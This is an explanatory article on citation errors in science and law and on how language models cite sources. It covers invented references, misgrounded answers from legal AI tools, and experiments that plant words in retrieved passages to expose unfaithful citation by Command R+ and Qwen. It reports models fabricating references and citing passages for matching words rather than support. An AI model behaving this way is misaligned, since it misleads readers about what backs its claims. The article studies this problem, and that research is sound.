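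Copied wording is better evidence that an author did not read a source than a copied page number is. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case in which Cole and Cole misquoted a passage from a book by Ortega in three places. Hoerman and Nowicke later found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three errors. Seven papers are too few to estimate a general rate, but the passage in those six evidently did not come directly from Ortega's book.

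### How citations can make a weak claim look established

Copying also affects which claims scientists come to believe. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

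Four papers, all from one laboratory, reported experimental data that supported the claim. Six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. Later authors cited the ten papers 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supportive papers. The laboratory behind the supportive papers also produced two of the six critical ones, one of which its researchers never cited again, although they made 104 citations to other experimental papers on the subject.

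Most of this would pass a test for quotation errors, because the four supportive papers do support the claim. The same problem arises when a model cites whichever retrieved passage supports its answer. Readers see the supporting source and don't learn that others contradict it.

Greenberg also found citations that misrepresented their sources. Three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. A related claim, that β amyloid appears before other damage to the muscle, had 37 supporting citations. Nine of these (24%) were what Greenberg calls "dead end citations", leading to papers with no statement about timing. Others led to papers that had offered the idea only as a hypothesis. One paper said the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as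 fact that they come first.

Greenberg studied one claim in one specialty and did not test whether it was true. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar network among 51 studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lung. The studies cited each other heavily, but only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation works.

A better-known example is a five-sentence letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in 1980. In it, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics, as Becker recounts in a *BMJ* editorial. In 2017, Leung and colleagues found 608 citations of the letter. According to The Daily Beast, 439 of the citing articles (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients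 were in hospital. Doctors went on to prescribe opioids to outpatients for chronic conditions such as bad backs, which the letter did not cover. CBS News quotes one citing article that described its patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* notes that citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, when the opioid painkiller OxyContin entered the market. The letter was already sixteen years old, but many more authors now had a use for a reference for the claim that opioids were safe.

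### Which errors are post-hoc attribution

A quotation error can occur whether or not the source influenced the claim. An author may use a paper but misunderstand it, or carelessly miscopy a number from it. Baethge and Jergas also mention authors who revise a paragraph but carelessly leave the old references in place. In post-hoc attribution, by contrast, the claim comes before the source.

| What the author did | Did the cited source influence the claim? | Would a quotation check find an error? |
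|---|---|---|
| Read the source and misreported it | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrote a sentence and left the old reference | Not the new sentence | Yes, if it no longer fits |
| Read a review and cited the review | Yes | Often, as a secondary quotation |
| Read a review and cited the original study unread | Only through the review | Only if the review was wrong |
| Wrote the claim, then found a paper that agreed | No | No |
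| Wrote the claim, then cited a paper by its title | No | Only if the paper doesn't support it |

The last three rows are post-hoc attribution, although a claim that cites an unread study may still come from that study indirectly. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls citing an unread study in this way an "invisible triangular citation" and treats it as improper.

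Counting citation errors can reward the wrong practice. Many researchers' definitions of an error include citing a review for a finding from another study, even if the review is what the author read. If the author instead copies the study's details from the review without opening the study, the reference looks correct. Editors have good reasons to ask for the original study, such as crediting the people who did the work, but an author can cite it without reading it.

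Copied references are post-hoc attribution if the author hadn't read the source, but the misprints can't establish that. Greenberg's dead-end citations are stronger evidence of post-hoc attribution, because a claim about timing can't have come from a paper that doesn't discuss timing. Some of them may be slips, though, such as a wrong number in the reference list. The one-sided citations in Greenberg's network may or may not be post-hoc. Some authors may have picked papers that agreed with them, but Greenberg thinks many had never heard of the critical data, because no review article mentioned it.

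Misreading is the least likely explanation for the errors in citing the 1980 letter, because its five sentences about hospital patients are hard to misunderstand. Most authors who left out the hospital had probably taken the claim from another paper or already believed it. This is an inference from the letter's length and the jump in 1996. Nobody has measured what share of quotation errors in general are post-hoc.

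### Invented references in the age of AI writing

References to papers that do not exist were once rare, but language models have made them more common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references among the 111 million in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. This kind of search always misses some real titles because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases, but the failure rate was stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise above that level as invented references.

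By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, its counterpart for biology. It was 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. If the trend continued to the end of the year, authors added about 147,000 invented references to the four collections in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published journal articles.

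In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they verified 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and classed 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. HealthDay gives a rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 verified references per paper, roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same collection a few months earlier.

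Much of this gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues excluded. According to Practical Neurology, they left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so this rule could have removed most of the invented references before the search began. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high, since it would include any increase in unmatched titles since 2022 that had other causes. Both teams still found a steep rise.

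Smaller audits, in which researchers confirmed individual cases, also show an increase in invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 (2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

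These rates cover all papers, because the auditors could not identify which ones were written with AI. Zhao and colleagues did find more invented references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated from word choice that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. If all of the invented references in PubMed Central (0.27% of the total) came from a similar share of papers, about 2% of the references in those papers were invented. That is a rough upper limit for biomedicine, and the rate was lower if more authors used AI.

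Even 2% is well below the 8% of quotations that had a major error before AI writing. Citing real papers that don't support the claim is probably still the larger problem, and a title search can't detect it. Baethge and Jergas's data end in 2022, so they can't show whether AI-assisted authors misrepresent real papers more or less often than others. False citations generated by models have also appeared in court filings, and made-up web addresses have appeared in research reports.

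In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models describe the work they cite. They took 1,746 papers from computational linguistics conferences and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, along with the paper's title and the section heading, and asked each model to write the missing sentence and name real papers to cite in it. Another model then judged whether each sentence supported the cited work, contrasted with it or merely mentioned it.

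The human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. The models turned 12.5% to 31.1% of the original contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but made the opposite change in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. Liu and colleagues matched 86.7% of the human authors' references to a database record, but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models', partly because the models had invented some.

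The test was harder for the models than for the authors, because the models had to guess from two neighbouring sentences that the authors disagreed with a paper. The judge also didn't see the cited papers, so the results don't show how many of the new sentences were false. The six models, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current. But a lack of information about the literature doesn't seem to explain the result, because GPT-5.1 was about as uncritical when Liu and colleagues let it search the web. If authors accept these uncritical sentences, papers with critical findings, like the six that Greenberg found were hardly ever cited, will be raised as objections even less often.

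## Citation errors in legal writing

Scientists cite sources mainly as evidence, but lawyers also cite them as authority. Under the doctrine of precedent, a court must follow earlier decisions of the courts above it, so a single decision that supports a lawyer's claim can settle a dispute. But a cited decision that doesn't support the claim gives the judge no reason to accept it, even if the claim is true.

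A typical American citation is *Hydrick v. Hunter*, 669 F.3d 937 (9th Cir. 2012). The decision begins on page 937 of volume 669 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit issued it in 2012. A lawyer who relies on a particular passage adds its page number, called a pincite.

Alsbrook (2025), in *Strong Democracies Need Reliable Citations*, calls a citation reliable if the source exists, readers can find it, and it accurately reflects the claim. Lawyers must also quote it correctly and check that it is still good law, meaning no later decision or statute has overturned it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors in real court filings into five kinds. The table adds a sixth, overruled authority.

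| What the citation must do | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a real case | Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a litigant in Nevada cited |
| Match the case's name to its number | Case name mismatch | A number given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Give the right page | Incorrect pincite | Page 511 for a passage on page 514 |
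| Quote exactly | Misquote | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" |
| Back the claim | Content misrepresentation | *Hydrick*, cited as a case about a parent and child |
| Still be good law | Overruled authority | *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, cited as current abortion law after 2022 |

A database lookup can find non-existent citations and mismatched names. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a checker needs the court's opinion to find wrong pincites, misquotes and misrepresentations. To find overruled authority, the checker also needs later decisions.

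The *Hydrick* example comes from *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024). As Alsbrook recounts, the lawyer described *Hydrick* as a parent's claim that officials had unlawfully removed their child from home. *Hydrick* was about confinement under California's Sexually Violent Predator Act, and the words "parent" and "child" appear nowhere in it. The lawyer had also cited two cases that don't exist, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal.

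In law, an authority can support a claim in different ways. Legal writers put signals such as "see also" and "cf." before a citation, and Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language for the *ABA Journal*, notes that each signal says something different about what the authority does. A case that supports a claim only by analogy can be cited after "cf.", but citing it without a signal is an error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that an authority must also fit the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. On a question of state law, a Texas judge need not follow a California decision, even if it states exactly what the lawyer claims. An entailment check would pass that citation because it only compares the claim with the cited text.

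### Error rates in human legal writing

There seems to be no good estimate of how often briefs, judicial opinions or law review articles miscite their sources, and no research comparable to the 46 studies behind the 17% figure for medicine. Law reviews check citations before publication, and *Citation Frustrations — And Solutions* (2000) describes how student staff check each article's substantive accuracy and confirm that its sources are still good law. But these checks don't seem to have led to a published error rate.

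The closest thing to an audit of citations in briefs comes from an experiment with a different purpose. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, then asked AI models to find them. One system also found more than ten citation typos made by the briefs' writers. This count can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers weren't looking for human errors and had chosen appellate briefs for their high quality. The system was also poor at spotting wrong page numbers.

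Lawyers use services called citators to check whether a case is still good law. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and flags any that treated it negatively, for example by overruling or criticising it. In 2018, the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared the three main American citators on 357 pairs of decisions. In each pair, at least one citator had reported that the later decision treated the earlier one negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite did so for more than two-thirds. According to a review of the study, all three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs (15%).

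KeyCite's advertising promised users that they could be "confident you're relying on valid law", but Hellyer concluded that the results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using". Niedringhaus (2019) quotes both in the review *Is it a “Good” Case?*.

Hellyer's sample left out any negative treatment that all three citators had missed, so the true miss rates could be higher. However, many of the errors were minor, and the services' ranking was less clear for the most serious errors. The citators may also have improved since 2018. But the study shows that a lawyer could check every case with a citator and still cite one that a court had overruled.

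### Why lawyers miscite

Lawyers copy citations, as physicists do. In Above the Law's *Lawyers Can Innocently Cite To Nonexistent Authorities*, a practising lawyer describes being tempted to paste passages from court opinions, citations included, because courts are assumed to cite correctly. The lawyer has checked such citations and found errors. The law blog Volokh Conspiracy advises lawyers always to read and cite the original source, to avoid repeating an intermediate source's mistakes, but concedes that many don't have the time. In law, unlike in physics, a misreading can become binding, because lower courts must follow an appeals court's ruling even if it rests on a misreading of an old case.

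Checking can also be expensive. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 a query, while free ones have gaps, lack official page numbers and don't show whether a case is still good law. Alsbrook also blames unequal access to legal information and a professional culture in which lawyers worry more about italicised commas than about whether a source supports the claim. Alsbrook also criticises "cleaned up" quotations, in which the writer silently removes brackets, ellipses and inner quotation marks. This makes a quotation easier to read but hides how the writer or an earlier court altered it.

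Lawyers also often start with the result the client needs and then search for cases that support it. This post-hoc attribution is part of an advocate's job. It creates a motive to stretch a case, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. Judges know that each side picks its cases, and they rely on the opponent to supply the ones left out. This partly makes up for the evidence lost when someone chooses a source because it agrees. How an advocate found a precedent also doesn't affect whether it binds the court.

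A judge's citations are supposed to give the reasons for the decision. If a judge decides a case and then has a clerk find precedents for the decision, the opinion misreports those reasons, even if every precedent supports the outcome. Alsbrook believes that legal citations are becoming "afterthoughts instead of building blocks", but does not measure how often this is true of judges.

In *Citation Stickiness*, Bennardo and Chew (2019) found that most of the cases cited in the federal opinions they studied had not appeared in the parties' briefs. The usual safeguard of an opponent who checks the citations was therefore weaker for those cases. The result doesn't show whether the judges found them before or after deciding.

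### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The companies that own the main American legal databases also sell AI tools that answer legal questions with citations. These tools use RAG, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its own. A hallucination is false output from a model, but the companies used the word inconsistently, sometimes only for invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study led from Stanford University.

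The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, which answered without any documents.

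Legal experts on the team graded each answer for correctness. They also graded the correct answers for groundedness, meaning whether the key claims cited valid legal sources. The table shows how this works for the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
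| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

A true statement with the wrong authority therefore gets the same result as a false statement, and a worse result than a true statement with no authority, because the tool has cited a source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, since a reader has to open and understand a real case to notice them.

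"Misgrounded" covers more than a lack of citation support. If a tool accurately reports a decision from the wrong jurisdiction, the answer counts as misgrounded even though the source supports it. The scheme doesn't measure citation faithfulness, because the graders could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which it had used.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
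|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others and excludes refusals and answers without citations. It shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The main rates combine incorrect and misgrounded answers, so they don't show how often a correct answer cited the wrong authority. Another grader independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

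Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. In another answer, it presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind the game *Second Life*, as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described a California decision on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that overturned it. Of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 61% involved a reasoning error of this kind, often though the tool had retrieved relevant documents. Poor retrieval was the most common problem for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations.

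Magesh and colleagues also suspected that Westlaw's tool wrote its statements first and added citations in a second pass. Several times it made a claim from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer, about when certain courts may decide a whole dispute, included an exception to the rule with no citation. The exception's wording appeared in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers thought the system might be blocking citations to any case with a red flag from KeyCite. If so, the filter left the bad law in the answer but hid the case that had probably influenced it. They couldn't confirm this because the product is closed.

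The percentages describe products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The researchers also chose difficult questions, so even then the rates weren't estimates for everyday use. Writers still quote the percentages as if they described current tools, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) does.

### Newer tests

There doesn't seem to be a comparable published rate for the 2026 versions of these tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviewed evaluations of legal AI and found that they are slow to produce and that each covers particular tools and tasks. In one of the studies it reviewed, law professors generally preferred AI answers to other professors' answers, but that preference doesn't show whether the citations are sound.

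The problem appears to have continued. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't stand for the stated principle. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither paper reports how common such errors are.

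Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight successive default ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or had mismatched names fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a November 2025 model that is no longer current. These rates don't include real cases that fail to support the claim. The newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose more obscure cases, which are harder to check.

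The same researchers tested whether AI can catch bad citations. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 82.8% of the errors in their test set, but only 47.6% of the passages it flagged were on the list of errors. It found 84.0% of the misrepresented cases and 18.2% of the wrong pincites. The figure for misrepresented cases may overstate GPT-5's ability. To get realistic examples, the researchers had added 300 model-written statements of what a case decided. Because 258 of these were wrong, a checker that flagged all of them would have scored well.

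*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) used a harder test, altering real citations by either replacing the case or keeping the case and changing the page. Fourteen models caught 93% to 100% of the replaced cases, but only 37% to 61% of the changed pages in judicial opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they missed an error, they had accepted the citation because its topic matched. A passage from the wrong page of the right case is often about the right subject, much like the source in a misgrounded answer. Automatic checks are therefore weakest on some of the errors that human readers are also likely to miss.

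### Invented authorities in court

The best-known legal citation error is the invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss an injury claim cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones in the case.

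By November 23, 2026, the database contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

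Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database had 1,455 cases on May 17, so it gained 879 in the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those were new, and the other 180 or so were older cases that Charlotin found late. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

The total counts only cases that were caught, so it is not an error rate. Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the AI use more than in passing, and in most entries the court had found or implied that someone relied on invented material. If neither the judge nor the opponent notices a false citation, the case never enters the database. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half the cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the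 Duty to Verify* reports that at the hearing the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have spotted the errors.

A rate would also need a denominator, such as the number of filings written with AI, which nobody knows. If AI use doubled while the error rate halved, the count would stay the same. Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to search. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most reported cases came from consumer chatbots, so the count is weak evidence about the professional tools that Magesh and colleagues tested.

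Trained lawyers also make these mistakes. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service had cited an invented case to the High Court. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer during an internet search (quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026).

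Removing the invented parts doesn't necessarily fix a citation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took fabricated quotation marks out of a brief but left the false legal claims in place. A lawyer can also be right about the law and still cite cases that don't exist. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says some lawyers caught with invented citations have won anyway, "because they were right on the merits".

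## Citations that follow matching words

To check whether a language model read a passage before citing it, researchers can change the passages in its prompt and see whether its citations change. They could also ask the model, but its answer may be no more faithful than the citation.

Wallat and colleagues suspected that models sometimes take an answer from memory and then cite whichever passage contains the same words. They call this post-rationalization and treat it as a special case of unfaithful behaviour. If they were right, adding a few words of the answer to an unrelated passage should be enough to make a model cite it.

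### The planting test

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. Cohere trained it specifically to answer from documents with citations, so it seemed more likely to cite faithfully than a system that attaches sources afterwards. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each of 1,444 questions, a retriever found 30 Wikipedia passages of 100 tokens, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went into the prompt.

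Cohere's standard prompt has Command R+ work in four stages. The model lists the relevant passages, lists the ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with them. But in 522 of 1,430 answers, the model cited only some of the passages it had chosen to cite.

Command R+ also marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually about four tokens. When a user asks who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it attaches passages 1 and 2 to the words "Carl Weathers". The test then has four steps:

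1. Command R+ answers the question from the five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this example, the passage is about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Command R+ answers the question again, with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for "Carl Weathers".

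The new answer cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage, which contains nothing about *Rocky* and ends mid-sentence with the actor's name.

Wallat and colleagues planted words in three kinds of passage: random passages retrieved for other questions, which they added to the original five; passages that Command R+ had listed as relevant but had not cited; and passages it had cited only for other words in the answer. They discarded the trials in which the model did not use the same words in its second answer.

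| Where the researchers planted the words | Trials | Same words in the new answer | Planted passage cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for other words | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The shares would fall to 9%, 39% and 35% if the discarded trials counted as trials in which the planting failed. These are the lowest values consistent with the counts.

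The 57% that Wallat and colleagues report is how often the planted words attracted a citation. They summarise the result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but they did not measure the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its citations to passages 1 and 2, and it may well have used both. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model might ignore the planted words and go on citing a passage it never used.

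Another problem is that planting could make an irrelevant passage relevant. A reader can't learn who played Apollo Creed from the name "Carl Weathers" at the end of a speech by Nixon, but almost could if the name came at the end of a passage about the cast of *Rocky*. In the published version of their paper, Wallat and colleagues added a check for this. They took the trials in which the model had cited the planted passage, gave the model that passage alone, and counted how often it still produced the original words. They then did the same with the passages it had originally cited.

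| Where the researchers had planted the words | Words recovered from the planted passage alone | Words recovered from all the originally cited passages |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 18 of 116 (16%) | 35 of 116 (30%) |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 57 of 273 (21%) | 111 of 273 (41%) |
| A passage the model had cited for other words | 40 of 290 (14%) | 115 of 290 (40%) |

Most of the planted passages therefore did not give the model enough information to produce the claim. But the researchers had expected the model to recover almost no claims from the planted passages and many more from the original ones. They suggest that the model's wording is unstable and that some of its original citations may also have been unfaithful.

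The same check raises a doubt about whether the answers came from memory. If Command R+ had learned in training that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed, it could have given that answer whichever passage was in its prompt. Yet with only the planted passage, it recovered the original words in at most about a fifth of trials. The prompt may have discouraged it from answering without a relevant source. If it didn't, many of the answers probably came from the retrieved passages, and only the choice of citation was superficial. The planting test is good evidence about how a model chooses its citations, but weak evidence about where its answers come from. Abbas and colleagues studied the source of the answers by changing the facts in the passages instead.

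### Adding a control

A model might cite an altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control, in which the model answers from the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words not planted})$$

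Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, partly to compare it with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, or reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen doesn't mark which words a citation covers, so they picked the four consecutive words with the most letters in the sentence and planted those. They then looked for the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original and checked which passage it cited.

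The one-citation rule makes this test stricter. Command R+ could add the Nixon passage to its existing citations, but Qwen has to drop its original citation to cite the planted passage.

The control has a different value for each kind of passage. For a relevant passage that the model had not cited, it is zero, and Khan and Bhuyan could work this out without running anything. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and they had set the model to always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. They had selected the passage because the sentence in that answer did not cite it. For these passages, the raw rate is therefore the effect of planting the words.

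Khan and Bhuyan also had to measure a control for random passages, because they replaced one of the uncited passages with a passage from another question, which changed the prompt even before they planted any words. Without the planted words, the four models cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 trials (0.2%), so almost all of the raw rate was again due to planting.

If researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate can be 100% for a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, Qwen cited the planted passage somewhere in 58 of 69 new answers (84%), but it had cited the passage in all 69 original answers because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen only passages that the model already cited. The calculated effect is therefore −16 percentage points, even though 84% looks high on its own. This doesn't mean that planting words discourages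 citations, because a rate that starts at 100% can't rise, and any change to the prompt may lead the model to rewrite its answer and drop a citation.

When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the control rate fell to zero and the effect was 13 points (9 of 69). The raw rate of 84% had overstated the effect more than sixfold.

This doesn't discredit the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for the same kind of passage, because they counted a citation only if it was attached to the same words. If Command R+ also gave the same answer to the same prompt every time, the control for that figure would be zero as well. However, Khan and Bhuyan object to how Wallat and colleagues discarded trials. Even with nothing planted, the four chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them the first time. Their reappearance therefore doesn't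 show that the planting worked, and Khan and Bhuyan scored every trial.

### How often the citation moved

Khan and Bhuyan used about 500 questions from each of four collections. Natural Questions, QAMPARI (questions with several correct answers) and HAGRID rely on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages. The table shows how planting affected Qwen before it was trained to search.

| Questions | Claims tested | Effect, relevant uncited passage | 95% confidence interval | Effect, random passage |
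|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the Wikipedia rate at roughly one citation in seven, but the total across all three Wikipedia collections is 145 of 1,123 claims, closer to one in eight. They could not tell why the rate for RAGTruth was so much lower. Its passages are not from Wikipedia and its answers are longer, and either difference could matter.

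The claims come only from questions that Qwen answered in the required format. On Natural Questions, it replied "I don't know" to 149 of 499 questions, and another 35 answers broke the one-citation rule. For 37% of the questions in Natural Questions, all five passages came from the same document, and moving a citation from one paragraph of an article to another is a fairly minor error. But HAGRID had no questions with all five passages from the same document, and the rate there was just as high.

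The result for relevant uncited passages is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with Command R+. Differences in scoring explain part of the gap, but even with every trial counted, the rate for Command R+ would be at least 39%. Much of the rest may come from the citation format, since Command R+ could add a citation without dropping another. The models also differ in size and training, and Wallat and colleagues planted the exact words that Command R+ had cited. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+.

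Khan and Bhuyan's Heath Ledger example was one of these cases. The question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Qwen at first cited passage 1, which says that Ledger played the part in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film. After the four words "Heath Ledger plays the" were planted at the end of a cartoon's plot summary, Qwen cited that summary instead, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

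### Whether the model was following instructions

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the passage after the planting may simply be obeying its prompt. The prompt tells it to answer only from the numbered passages and to cite them, and the passage now does contain words from the claim. They suggest checking a sample of the cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies, but they have not done so.

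The objection is partly right in the Ledger example, because a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" nearly states the claim. But the sentence is unfinished and the passage doesn't mention the film, while passage 1 states the whole claim. A careful writer who could cite only one would choose passage 1.

The random passages test the objection better because their subject can't complete the claim. If the model moved its citations only when the planted passage seemed to state the answer, random passages should have had no effect. On Natural Questions, they had about three-quarters of the effect of relevant ones, and on QAMPARI and HAGRID they had about half. So a related subject may explain up to half of the effect on those two collections, but the matching words alone seem to explain the rest. The comparison is not exact, because using a random passage also meant removing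 one of the original five.

The citation follows the wording, not the passage's support for the claim. This is true even if, as a defender of the model could argue, the prompt only requires the cited passage to contain the words, which the random passage does. The position of the words may also have contributed. Khan and Bhuyan always planted them at the end of a passage, so their results can't separate the effect of the words from any preference for text in that position.

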